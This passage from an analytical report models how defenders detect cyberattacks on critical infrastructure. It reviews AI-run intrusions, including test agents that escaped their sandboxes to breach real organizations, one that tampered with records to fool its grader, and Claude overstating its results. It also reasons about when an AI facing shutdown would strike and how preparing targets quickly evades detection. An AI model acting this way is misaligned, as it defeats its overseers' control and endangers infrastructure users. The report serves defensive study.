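Records at the farms were destroyed, so the length of the intrusions is uncertain. If the attacker held all 30 farms from 8 December, the total is 630 foothold-days, and the expected number of discoveries is three or four at the espionage rate or one or two at the BRICKSTORM rate. If most of the access dates from Christmas Day, when the intruder was active at every farm with controllers from one particular maker, the expected number is below one. These substations usually have no staff on site, so the true detection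 rate was probably lower than either of these rates.

Early discovery thus did nothing to prevent the strike, but the damage was small, partly because of the choice of targets. CERT Polska found that losing the output of all 30 farms would not have destabilized the grid. The Record reported that a senior minister said the attacks came "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people. That claim is hard to reconcile with the technical findings, although the figure is similar to the number of customers who get heat from the large plant.

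On the day of the attack, security software at the large plant reacted as soon as the program began to alter files, and it also stopped a second attempt with a modified version. At the smaller plant, operators began restoring equipment at about 7:30, half an hour after the attack began and well before the intruder left. A single organization can therefore reduce the damage it suffers in a strike by responding within seconds or hours, even if nobody has discovered the campaign. This would be harder if many organizations failed together, because each would have less outside help and perhaps no power or phones.

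### Why fear of discovery can hasten a strike

An attacker who learns of a discovery may strike before defenders finish their work. The model by Axelrod and Iliev helps to show when this would make sense. For a resource with Persistence *P* and Stealth *S*, let *a* be the chance that the stakes in a given year reach the attacker's threshold, *G* the average gain when they do, and *w* the present worth of a gain one year away. The value *V* of the resource is then

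*V* = *a*(*G* + *wSV*) + (1 − *a*)*wPV*.

In a year when the stakes are high enough, the attacker strikes, collects the gain, and has probability *S* of keeping the resource. In any other year, the attacker waits, collects nothing, and has probability *P* of keeping it. Striking now therefore beats waiting whenever the current stakes exceed *w*(*P* − *S*)*V*.

A synchronized strike exposes every foothold, so *S* is close to zero and the threshold becomes *wPV*. Lower Persistence reduces this threshold both directly and by making the resource less valuable. Axelrod and Iliev model a world of rare but very important events with six equally likely stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. The next table applies their equation to those stakes, with zero Stealth and *w* = 0.9.

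| Persistence over a year (%) | Lowest stakes worth a strike | Chance that a given year's stakes justify a strike |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 32 | 1 in 6 |
| 90 | 16 | 1 in 3 |
| 50 | 8 | 1 in 2 |
| 10 | 1 | Certain |

An attacker with secure footholds waits for a major crisis. If a public hunt then cuts the Persistence of the whole set of footholds from 90 to 10 percent, the attacker's best option is to strike immediately, whatever the stakes.

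In this example, however, even the worst year offers a small gain. For a government at peace, a strike on another country's power and water could start a war, so the payoff may actually be negative. If so, waiting is the better choice under the equation, even if the footholds are lost. China's conduct since May 2023 fits this, as years of publicity and evictions have not provoked a strike. The danger is greater in a crisis, when leaders already think war is likely and see their footholds disappearing.

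Striking early also has disadvantages. Axelrod and Iliev discuss an attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco that they attribute to Iran. They think Iran felt pressed to answer Stuxnet quickly. The attack reached 30,000 workstations, but mistakes in the program suggested haste. The company cleaned up within four days, and the attack never reached its critical systems, which were on isolated networks. If discovery forced an attacker to act early, it would likewise have to use whatever footholds were ready, so defenders would face a smaller strike, but sooner.

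Some attackers have no reason to wait. Axelrod and Iliev note that for a terrorist group intent on harm, the stakes may be about the same every year, in which case the best policy is to use a resource as soon as possible. Such a group would strike once its last foothold was ready, so defenders would have less time to find the intrusions than if a government were holding them for a war.

Better tools for finding software flaws may also shorten the life of a foothold that depends on an unrepaired flaw. Axelrod and Iliev argued in 2014 that more effort spent on finding flaws would make each one less likely to remain usable and lead those holding it to use it sooner. Ferren and colleagues write that AI models can now find and exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them, and can also harden the same software at scale.

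Attackers can react only to discoveries they know about, so defenders have a reason to keep discoveries secret. Lumen's Black Lotus Labs spent about three years quietly tracking and disrupting Volt Typhoon's newer network, warning victims and helping government agencies, before it published a full account. Private warnings are less likely to provoke the attacker, but they reach only the victims that someone has already identified. Protecting the others usually requires publishing what to look for, which the attacker can also read.

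### What exposure costs a state and an AI

A state whose intrusions are exposed loses time and some access and faces some diplomatic trouble, but it keeps nearly everything it used to break in, including its hackers, budget and training. Its operators usually work where no victim can arrest them. Ferren and colleagues judge that American offensive cyber operations have disrupted individual Chinese campaigns without meaningfully degrading China's capacity, and that attempts at deterrence have not changed China's behaviour. Volt Typhoon, for example, continued operating after it lost its routers.

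An AI system that acts against its operator's wishes could lose far more from discovery than a state. If it runs only on computers that the operator controls, the operator can shut it down, leaving nobody to use the remaining footholds or try again. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of reaching the strike without exposure, a state that can make five independent attempts has a 41 percent chance that at least one succeeds, compared with 10 percent for an AI that gets only one.

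Shutting down the attacker also shortens the response lag, because defenders no longer have to find every foothold before the strike. Suppose they could trace an intrusion to the AI and have it stopped within five days, instead of spending 60 days cleaning up networks. Over 90 days, the chance of discovering at least one of ten footholds in time would rise from 82 to 99 percent at the espionage rate, and from 53 to 88 percent at the BRICKSTORM rate.

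This advantage depends on investigators realizing that the intruder is an AI and working out who operates it. If they take it for a human group, they will clean up one network at a time and the lag will stay long. The operator then has to act, which may mean switching off a system that many customers rely on, though OpenAI has already quarantined one of its models. Shutting down the AI also does not stop software that, like NotPetya, needs no further instructions.

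An AI that has copied itself to computers outside its operator's control is closer to a state's position, because it can lose one copy and continue. The same is true of a government or criminal group that uses AI as a tool. If the provider closes its account, it can open another or switch to a model with downloadable weights, which no provider can withdraw.

The threat of shutdown also affects when an AI would strike. An operator may retrain or replace a model for reasons unrelated to any intrusion. If there is an even chance of that within a year, the plan's Persistence over that year cannot exceed 50 percent, however well hidden the footholds are. Axelrod and Iliev's reasoning implies that an AI facing this risk should strike earlier than a state would, and so probably with fewer footholds.

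A state whose intrusions are discovered can keep the peace by holding back, but an AI that expects to be shut down may have nothing to gain by doing so. A strike might not save it, since a blackout could cut off the data centres it runs on and the operator could still switch it off. But defenders can't count on it to hold back for those reasons. Whoever traces a foothold to an AI system therefore has good reason to get the system stopped before the victims begin any visible clean-up.

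## How AI-run intrusions have been discovered

An AI system that broke into many networks would leave traces on those networks and on the computers that ran it. Victims can monitor their own networks, and the company that provides the model may be able to monitor the computers running it. An intruder working by hand has no model provider who could observe them. The table lists intrusions from 2025 and 2026 in which AI agents did much of the work.

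| Case | Targets | Organizations breached | Time to discovery | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign using Claude, 2025 | About 30 | A handful | Not published | The model's provider |
| OpenAI models at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Mainly 1 | Mainly 1 | About 2 days | The victim |
| Claude models in security tests, from April 2026 | About 9,000 systems scanned in one test | 3 | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest | The model's developer |
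| Campaign using DeepSeek | Over 460 | 3 confirmed | Not published | Outside researchers |
| Espionage campaign, August and September 2026 | At least 19 | 10 | Under 15 weeks | Outside researchers |

The 15 weeks in the last row are the time from the campaign's earliest possible start to the day the researchers published, so discovery took less than 15 weeks.

### A campaign seen from the provider's side

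In mid-September 2025 the AI company Anthropic noticed that someone was using its Claude models to break into other organizations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

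At its peak, the group's operation sent Claude thousands of requests, at a sustained rate of several per second. Anthropic says this sustained activity eventually triggered detection. It gives no start date for the campaign, so nobody outside the company can calculate the dwell time.

Linking the intrusions was far easier than in the SolarWinds case, because Anthropic could see attacks on many organizations from one place. It mapped the operation in ten days, banning accounts as it found them. Defenders normally find one intrusion and then look for the wider campaign, but Anthropic found the campaign first and then told victims about their intrusions.

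Banning the accounts did not necessarily remove the intruders from the victims' networks. Anthropic found signs that the group had passed lasting access to other teams after the AI had collected the intended data. Anthropic can see only the use of Claude, so it would not have seen those teams' activity if they used another model or none.

A provider watches the work of an intrusion, whereas a victim can also notice a foothold that is merely sitting there. An idle foothold sends no requests to any model. The provider's chance of noticing therefore depends on how much work the AI does, and waiting adds nothing to it. Let *F* be the total foothold-days and *r* the victims' daily detection rate, as before. If preparation takes *W* units of work and the provider notices each unit at a rate *c*, then

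P(nobody notices) = e^(−(*rF* + *cW*)).

Each added target raises both terms, but a longer wait raises only the first.

The AI provider matters more for exposing a whole campaign than for making the first discovery. If an attacker holds ten footholds for 90 days, defenders discover them at the BRICKSTORM rate, and one discovery in four exposes the whole campaign, the chance of exposure is about 40 percent. That chance rises to 64 percent under two illustrative assumptions: the provider has a 5 percent chance of noticing the work on each target, and noticing any of it exposes everything.

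Anthropic also found that Claude often overstated its results, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work, so the group's human operators had to check its claims. Anyone planning a synchronized strike would face the same problem, because they would need to know which footholds are real, and a victim might notice each check.

### Hugging Face and OpenAI

In July 2026, Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, detected an intruder that turned out to be a group of AI agents running in OpenAI's security tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were supposed to have no internet access, but they got online anyway and looked for the answers to their test. An internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release did most of this.

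Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the discovery to automated monitoring, which uses language models to help separate real warnings from daily noise. The agents entered on Saturday 11 July. The disclosure, published on Thursday 16 July, says the company detected the intrusion earlier that week, so discovery took about two days. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend had slowed the company down.

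Two days is very fast by the standards of espionage. At the BRICKSTORM rate, the chance of catching an intruder within two and a half days is 0.6 percent. Even at the first-week detection rate in Mandiant's 2024 cases, which include many easily detected criminal intrusions, the chance is about 18 percent.

This intruder was unusually active, though. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* reports that investigators recovered about 17,600 actions it took between 9 and 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that 7,677 of these were on 11 July. The agents went from a single machine to administrator-level control in several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

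OpenAI had the same agents inside its own network and took much longer to understand what it was seeing. Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | What defenders noticed or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a security test and let the test continue |
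| 5 July | After agents had overloaded a server, staff found an administrator-level breach, took the server offline and revoked credentials |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the tests |
| 11 July | Agents entered Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion |
| 19 July | Another alert led OpenAI to a fresh breach of its own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its breach to the one at Hugging Face |
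| 23 July | OpenAI had shut down all work using that family of models and locked the models away |

The response on 27 June is the most troubling case for the argument from detection. An outside victim might need weeks to work out that an intruder is an AI and who operates it. OpenAI's staff knew both when they investigated the alert, two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face, yet the on-call responders advised that nobody needed to stop the test. As in Ukraine in 2015, defenders had found the intruder but did not see what its activity might lead to. The people who led the response on 5 July did not understand why the agents' messages to each other mattered, although another team had noticed such messages in May.

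Removal also failed at first. Agents regained internet access and rebuilt their message channel on 8 July, the day after the tests resumed. On 19 July a different OpenAI model came across material earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access.

The earlier comparison between a state and an AI attacker assumed that defenders could trace an intrusion to an AI and have it stopped within five days. OpenAI took four days counting from the alert on 19 July, or 26 counting from the alert on 27 June. Although it was searching its own computers for its own model, it missed one version, which ran for another six days before OpenAI found it and shut it down on 29 July.

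The two companies linked their cases by matching traces, as investigators of human intruders do. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials and found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Three days before OpenAI made contact about the credentials, it had asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected its data, not yet knowing that its own models were responsible.

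When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, their safeguards blocked the material because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

OpenAI had monitoring software that reads a model's written reasoning, but it was not running on these tests. OpenAI calculates that its current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic for other attacks, because OpenAI refined its monitoring techniques with hindsight from this incident and these agents discussed their plans openly. A model preparing a strike would have a strong reason to mislead human reviewers. OpenAI found little evidence that these agents tried to, although some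 tampered with their records to fool the software that graded them.

For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This would prevent a delay like the one after the June alert, provided that the monitor rates the alert as severe and staff follow the rule.

### Three breaches in old test records

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records. It began two days later with 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that by the next day Anthropic had found six runs in which models had broken into a total of three real organizations. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but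 a configuration error had left the connection open.

Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three victims, and neither had noticed anything. In one test, a model scanned about 9,000 systems for a target. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that ran the test environment knew about the open connection until the review, so apparently no one had traced the scan back to them. The only defence known to have reacted was that of a public software registry, which automatically removed a malicious file that a model had uploaded. By then the file had been available for about an hour and had run on 15 systems, including one at a security company that became one of the three victims.

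Anthropic searched its test runs whether or not a victim had complained, so these cases are closer to a fair sample than records of intrusions that somebody noticed.

The sample is tiny, with only two victims. Both would miss such an intrusion a quarter of the time if each had an even chance of noticing it, and 4 percent of the time if each had an 80 percent chance. It is reasonable to add Hugging Face to the sample, because OpenAI's alert on 19 July would probably have uncovered that breach even if Hugging Face had missed it. That makes one victim in three that noticed, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that victims nearly always notice AI intruders, but doesn't support a precise rate. These intrusions were also probably brief, since each model was working on a single test. The victims therefore had little time to notice an intrusion in progress, though they had up to 16 weeks to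 find the traces.

Anthropic's search for breaches took about a day, even though only one run in 23,500 contained one. It had kept transcripts of what the models did, whereas many BRICKSTORM victims no longer had records from the time of entry. A developer with good records can therefore reconstruct an AI's intrusions quickly, but someone first has to suspect an intrusion. Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring the tests in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

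Both companies were running their models without the safeguards on their public products, to measure what the models could do. Anthropic says its public safeguards would have blocked this behaviour. In the first half of 2026, two leading developers therefore monitored some of their own tests less closely than they monitored their customers. An AI that acted against its operator's wishes might well get its first opportunity to do so in such a test.

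### Campaigns without an American provider

AI Risk Explorer's *An Inflection Point in AI-Led Cyberattacks* notes that observers of the 2025 campaign wondered why a Chinese group would use an American company's models when that made detection more likely. Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported two later campaigns that used Chinese models.

Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) describes 25 operations that one operator or a small team ran against at least 19 organizations in August and September 2026. The attackers gained access or took data at ten of the organizations. Seven of the targets were in the semiconductor and advanced manufacturing supply chain, three worked in defence or defence policy, and four worked in human rights and civil society. Unit 42 judges with moderate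 confidence that the purpose was to collect intelligence for China. Zorz (2026) summarizes the findings in *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework*.

The attackers tried to enter all 19 organizations within two weeks, often giving the AI little more than a target and a one-line goal. A human team would have struggled to work on so many at once. AI lets an attacker prepare its targets in parallel without hiring more teams, which keeps the number of foothold-days low.

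Each operation lasted between 20 minutes and a little over 50 hours. If the attackers spent 50 hours in each of the ten organizations and then left, they accumulated about 21 foothold-days. The chance that at least one victim would notice in that time is 11 percent at the espionage rate and 5 percent at the BRICKSTORM rate. At the first-week rate from Mandiant's 2024 cases, 8 percent a day, it would be about 80 percent. The right figure depends on whether an AI's first hours in a network look more like a careful spy's or an ordinary criminal's, and Unit 42's published findings don't show which. The attackers also created lasting access at one semiconductor company, so they may have stayed longer there.

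The other campaign was much less successful. A Chinese-speaking attacker combined manual work with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used as what Unit 42 calls an autonomous offensive operator. IT Brew reports that the attacker tried to exploit more than 460 targets and that Unit 42 could confirm success at only three.

Defenders can also notice failed attempts. If each of the roughly 457 failures had a 1 percent chance of alerting someone, the chance of at least one alert would be 99 percent. But an organization that notices a failed attempt has little reason to think it is part of a large campaign. No one is known to have complained about Anthropic's scan of 9,000 systems.

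An attacker can run a model with downloadable weights without going through a provider. The attackers in the August and September campaign used GLM 5.2 for 13 of their 25 operations and versions of DeepSeek for the rest, and neither model refused the work. Hugging Face had also used GLM 5.2, and saw it as an advantage that none of its sensitive data left its own machines. Attackers who run the model on their own machines get the same privacy. If these attackers instead used GLM and DeepSeek as online services, the companies behind the models could have noticed, but neither company appears to have reported doing so.

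#### The attacker's own records

Unit 42 learned how long the operations in the larger campaign ran, which model each one used and what the attackers' software had logged. Victims' networks would not normally contain such details, so the researchers had probably obtained some of the attackers' own records. EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026) reports that they still could not link every operation to a specific target.

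AI agents tend to produce such records because they need notes to continue a long task or to hand it to another agent. In the 2025 campaign, Claude documented every phase as it went, which let different operators take over the work. Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed the agents' actions from logs the agents left on an outside computing service.

An attacker preparing to strike many targets has to keep a list of its footholds somewhere, and whoever finds the list can find every foothold, largely regardless of how well each victim watches its network. Human groups keep notes too, but an automated campaign may depend on them more. If an attacker protected its records well, researchers would not have this source, and the campaign would be less likely to appear in a report like Unit 42's.

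### Are AI attackers conspicuous, or only the known ones?

An optimistic reading of these cases is that AI attackers are easier to find than people. They act at a speed that looks abnormal to anyone watching, and in one case they triggered an alert by overloading a server they were using. They also leave long records, and the company that provides the model may notice them. Dekel and Fakterman (2026) report in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* that agents in the campaigns they tracked used standard tools but left distinct operational traces, which defenders could learn to look for in many networks at once.

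On a pessimistic reading, only the conspicuous attackers have been discovered, a bias that also affects dwell-time statistics. Somebody also has to find out that the intruder was an AI. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a ransomware attack on a company, on a scale that would normally take people around two weeks. The attacker volunteered during negotiations that AI agents had done the work. A spy or a saboteur would not have said so, and investigators might have attributed the attack to a skilled human team. Some of the intrusions in ordinary statistics may therefore already be the work of AI.

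Controlled tests avoid the first filter, since researchers know about every attack. In the *Synthetic APTs* tests described earlier, an AI defender noticed the AI attacker in seven of the ten runs in which the attacker made progress. If ten targets each had the same 70 percent chance of noticing an attacker, at least one almost certainly would. But a water utility without a night shift is in a much weaker position than the test defender, which was guarding a small network, had time to prepare and had been set up to expect an attack.

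The two readings are partly about different attackers. The optimistic one applies to agents that work fast and do little to hide, as most of these did. The models in OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests had little reason to be discreet, because they were trying to solve a set task, and Anthropic's models believed for much of the time that the systems they attacked were part of an exercise. There was still some concealment, since Hugging Face had to separate the agents' real effects from decoy activity.

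An attacker could also work more slowly. The 17,600 actions recovered at Hugging Face would come to about 200 a day if spread evenly over a 90-day preparation window, compared with 7,677 on the busiest day. Slowing down would reduce the risk of discovery from activity but increase the risk from holding footholds for longer, and the attacker would give up part of the advantage of using AI. The net effect on the risk of discovery depends on how much comes from activity and how much from waiting, which can't be determined from dwell-time figures.

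AI developers are also less dependable at detecting intrusions than the 2025 case suggests. In that case, Anthropic caught a paying customer who used its models heavily. In the two cases that arose from developers' own tests, one developer saw signs for almost two months before it understood them, and the other saw nothing until it went looking. An attacker who runs a model from downloaded weights may have no developer watching, and OpenAI expects open models to soon match the abilities of those that entered Hugging Face.

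AI Risk Explorer quotes a forecast by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027, but Hugging Face described its intruder in July 2026 as an autonomous system that drove the attack from end to end. The British agency also expected automation to make attackers much better at evading detection. The public cases offer little support for that so far, though successful evasion would keep a case from becoming public.

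### Data and test answers

Nearly all of these intruders were looking for information. The two espionage campaigns collected intelligence, OpenAI's agents were looking for answers to their test, and Anthropic's models for hidden text that would count as a solution. The ransomware attacker wanted money. None of them is known to have reached OT. The 2025 campaign's first targets included chemical manufacturers, the closest any of these cases comes to OT, but Anthropic does not say whether the group got into any of them.

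An agent that finishes its task in two days also provides little evidence of how long a foothold can survive once the agent has gone quiet. The 2025 group seems to have passed persistent access to other teams, which would be the best evidence, but Anthropic's account ends too early to show how long that access lasted. These cases also don't show how an AI would behave while learning to operate a particular power plant. In Ukraine, human intruders spent at least six months inside the power companies before they caused the 2015 outage. If an AI had to learn by experimenting on the plant's own equipment, the staff would have more chances to notice it than any victim in these cases had, but they might have fewer if it could learn from stolen documents on its own computers.

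## An estimate for an AI attacker

Suppose an AI system tries to disrupt fifty organizations at the same moment, ten each in power, water, telecommunications, banking and rail. Defenders' chance of stopping it depends heavily on how many days the AI needs to prepare each target, and nobody has measured this for a real plant. The table lists the inputs to a rough estimate.

| Input | Value | Basis |
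|---|---|---|
| Number of targets | 50 | Assumed |
| Median dwell time | 122 days | Measured by Mandiant, for espionage that somebody found |
| Detection rate | 0.57 percent a day | Inferred from that median |
| Preparation time per target | 3 days | Assumed |
| How conspicuous the AI is, compared with a human spy | 1 or 5 times | Assumed |
| Share of discoveries that expose the campaign | 1 in 4 | Inferred from four discoveries |
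| Response lag | 7 days | Assumed |

Three days is a little longer than the longest operation in the August and September 2026 campaign that Unit 42 described, but those attackers wanted data and did not have to learn how machinery works. Seven days is a fast response for a whole country. OpenAI took four days after the later of two alerts to shut down its own models on its own computers, and the Ukrainian power companies did nothing for months.

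### Slow, fast and conspicuous preparation

In Case A, the attacker prepares fifty targets one after another over 150 days and keeps every foothold until the strike. It holds each foothold for about 75 days on average, or about 3,750 foothold-days in total. In Case B, it prepares all fifty at once and strikes after three days, for at most 150 foothold-days. Case C is the same as Case B, except that victims are five times as likely to notice the AI on any given day.

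| Case | Expected discoveries | Chance of any discovery (%) | Chance of a discovery at least 7 days before the strike (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: one at a time | 21 | over 99.9 | over 99.9 |
| B: all at once | 0.85 | 57 | 0 |
| C: all at once, conspicuous | 4.3 | 99 | 0 |

In Case A, defenders make 21 discoveries if the attacker replaces each lost foothold immediately. If it doesn't, they find about 17 of the original fifty. The first discovery would probably come within four weeks, when the attacker holds about nine footholds and has four months of work left. Even if only one discovery in four exposes the campaign, defenders have a 99 percent chance of exposing it in time.

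In Cases B and C, the strike comes four days before defenders are ready, even if a victim raises the alarm in the first hour. Making the AI five times as conspicuous makes it almost certain that somebody notices it, but does not prevent the strike.

Case C is probably more realistic than Case B. The 122-day median covers many quiet months, but an attacker who strikes after three days is present only just after entry, when Mandiant's cases show the most discoveries. Mandiant's 2024 cases without ransomware had a first-week discovery rate of 8 percent a day. At that rate, about eleven of the fifty victims would notice something before the strike. Tests also suggest that AI agents are easy to notice. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) ran six AI systems in simulated company networks, some of which had decoys and active defences, and the systems set off decoys and left warning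 signs. But Paul Shaver of the security firm Armadin says that agents can already explore a network without necessarily triggering alerts (Sabin, 2026, *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*).

### A narrow threshold

The result changes quickly once the preparation window is longer than the response lag. The next table keeps the seven-day lag and assumes the attacker holds all fifty footholds for the whole window. Its lowest detection rate is the rough figure for the SolarWinds campaign.

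| Preparation window (days) | Timely discovery at 0.02% a day (%) | At the BRICKSTORM rate, 0.25% (%) | At the espionage rate, 0.57% (%) | At five times the espionage rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or less | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 3 | 31 | 57 | 99 |
| 14 | 7 | 58 | 86 | over 99.9 |
| 30 | 21 | 94 | 99.9 | over 99.9 |
| 90 | 56 | over 99.9 | over 99.9 | over 99.9 |

With fifty targets at the espionage rate, the chance of a timely discovery rises from zero for a seven-day window to 90 percent for a 15-day window. With five targets, reaching 90 percent would take an 88-day window. A long list of targets therefore seriously handicaps an attacker who needs a few weeks but barely affects one who needs a few days. The detection argument, in which the number of targets is the main obstacle, holds only for windows above the threshold.

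Very quiet attackers are a partial exception. At a detection rate of 0.02 percent per target per day, defenders would miss nearly half of all fifty-target campaigns even with a 90-day window.

### How fast agents work in tests

Agents already take over ordinary office networks far faster than Case B requires. Booz Allen, a consulting firm that sells cyber defences, ranks AI models in its *Cyber Weapon Index* by how well they attack test networks. In one edition, the top model, Claude Opus 5, gained full administrative control in every attempt at both scenarios. *Reimagining Cyber for a Faster Fight* describes another of the firm's tests, in which an autonomous attacker took control of a company's whole network domain within six minutes. A conventional security team needed 45 minutes just to get from the first alert to the incident commander's approval. Lohn lists defenders' heavier bureaucracy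 among the advantages that writers attribute to attackers.

Results are weaker on larger networks. In tests by Liu and colleagues on 156 machines in eight networks, the best system completed 32 percent of the tasks that involved spreading from a first foothold, and 46 percent when given detailed hints. That system used GPT-5.5, which is no longer among the strongest models.

Several groups have also tested AI on industrial systems.

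| Test | Result | What the test left out |
|---|---|---|
| Dragos OT competition, 2025 | An AI agent solved 32 of 34 challenges | Live plants |
| Simulated water treatment plant, summer 2025 | Three hours to recreate an attack, instead of several weeks | Building the agent's tools |
| AISI's "Cooling Tower", May 2026 | Success in 3 of 10 attempts | Defenders, and the initial break-in |
| Frenos, October 2026 | Three of ten models produced working attack plans about 90 percent of the time | Carrying out the plans |
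| Booz Allen's OT laboratory, October 2026 | Agents met every objective in eight scenarios | A working plant |

The Dragos competition gave specialists in industrial security puzzles that involved tasks such as analysing malware and recorded network traffic. Alias Robotics' *Dragos OT CTF 2025* reports that the company's agent briefly held first place, and *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (2025) reports that it finished in the top ten. The puzzles test knowledge that defenders need as much as attackers do.

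For the water plant, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory had Claude recreate attacks on a physical model of a treatment works so that defenders could test their protections repeatedly. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* reports the laboratory's estimate of the time this saved. Experts had built some of Claude's tools beforehand, and the version used, Claude Sonnet 4, was much weaker than current models.

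AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, runs a simulated seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview failed, but AISI found that it got stuck in the office part of the network, so the test did not show whether it could handle the industrial part. A later version succeeded three times in ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of security tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview was well ahead of that trend. Models will therefore probably do better than three in ten by December.

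The Frenos tests covered only planning, and the models received information about their targets in advance. Results varied a lot between models. Sabin reports that the best foreign model with downloadable weights succeeded in 36 percent of attempts and the best American one in 5 percent. At that time, an attacker who avoided AI providers so that they wouldn't notice the activity would have had to use a much weaker planner.

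Booz Allen's laboratory results are the strongest evidence that an AI could prepare industrial targets in days. The agents worked with unfamiliar equipment, adapted when blocked, and moved physical machinery. Townsend (2026) reports in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* that they got from the edge of the network to the control systems in just over 16 minutes. If real plants were like this laboratory, three days per target would be more than enough.

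### What slows an attack on a real plant

Moving a machine in a laboratory is easier than causing a lasting outage at a chosen hour in a plant whose staff are trying to keep it running. The best publicly documented AI-assisted attempt on a real utility failed. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker used Claude and GPT models against several Mexican government organizations, including the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey area. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that within hours of gaining access to the utility's office network, Claude recognized a system connected to the utility's operational technology, although the attacker had shown no earlier interest in such systems. Claude's attempts to get into that system failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker ever reached the operational technology. The utility's network was breached in January, and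 outside researchers discovered the campaign at least several weeks later, in late February, when they recovered a large collection of the attacker's materials.

Dragos concluded that real attackers were not yet using AI to disrupt infrastructure autonomously, and that AI had made this attacker faster but given it no new industrial capability. Attackers have since shown more interest in industrial equipment. In August 2026, CISA, the FBI and other agencies warned that attackers were using AI against a widely used family of industrial controllers in sectors including water, energy, manufacturing and food, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026).

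An experiment by the security firm Forescout illustrates the difficulty of testing. Its researchers used Claude to adapt an attack on one industrial controller to another model from the same maker. *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the process took hours, which would fit within a three-day plan, but ended with the controller permanently disabled. A controller that fails days before a strike may halt part of the plant and prompt engineers to investigate. Sabin notes that even a failed attack can disrupt industrial systems, because they are sensitive to unexpected commands. An attacker who wants fifty organizations to fail together has to get reliable results without such accidents, though one who only wants to break equipment may not mind them.

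An unreliable attacker would also have to target more sites. If it succeeded at three industrial sites in ten, as in AISI's test, it would have to try about 33 to succeed at ten, and staff might notice any of the 23 failures. Repeated attempts at the same site could improve those odds, but they take time and create more chances of discovery.

Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The End of the Gray Zone?* that cyber operations have had little effect in war largely because of human limits, such as how many campaigns a team can run at once, and that AI can lift those limits. They also point out that military use, unlike spying, requires predictable results at a planned time. Their example of a well-timed operation is a brief power cut in Caracas as American forces moved in, but that was a single operation. AI can more easily supply the labour for fifty simultaneous intrusions than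 the knowledge of how fifty particular plants will react.

The Ukrainian attack gives a rough idea of the speed-up needed. An AI would have to work about 80 times as fast as those intruders to fit the 19 months of preparation that Maschmeyer counts into seven days. The water-plant experiment, which cut several weeks of work to three hours, suggests that this is possible for some tasks. But suppose AI makes 95 percent of the work a hundred times faster and cannot speed up the rest, perhaps because it involves waiting to see how a plant runs at different times of the week. Preparation would still take 34 days, 29 of them for the remaining 5 percent.

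#### When only some targets are slow

The same strike can include fast and slow targets. Suppose the twenty power and water companies take 30 days each, while the thirty other organizations take three days each and the attacker leaves them until last. The attacker accumulates 690 foothold-days, and defenders make about four discoveries. The chance that they make at least one discovery seven or more days before the strike is 93 percent, and any discovery that early would be at a power or water company. If one discovery in four exposes the campaign, the chance that it is exposed that early is 48 percent.

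The attacker could avoid this risk by giving up control of machinery and only disabling office computers, as NotPetya did. That might well fit into three days, but the power and water would probably stay on in many places. Under these assumptions, the detection argument is much stronger against a long, precisely controlled blackout than against widespread damage to computers.

### Footholds with something in common

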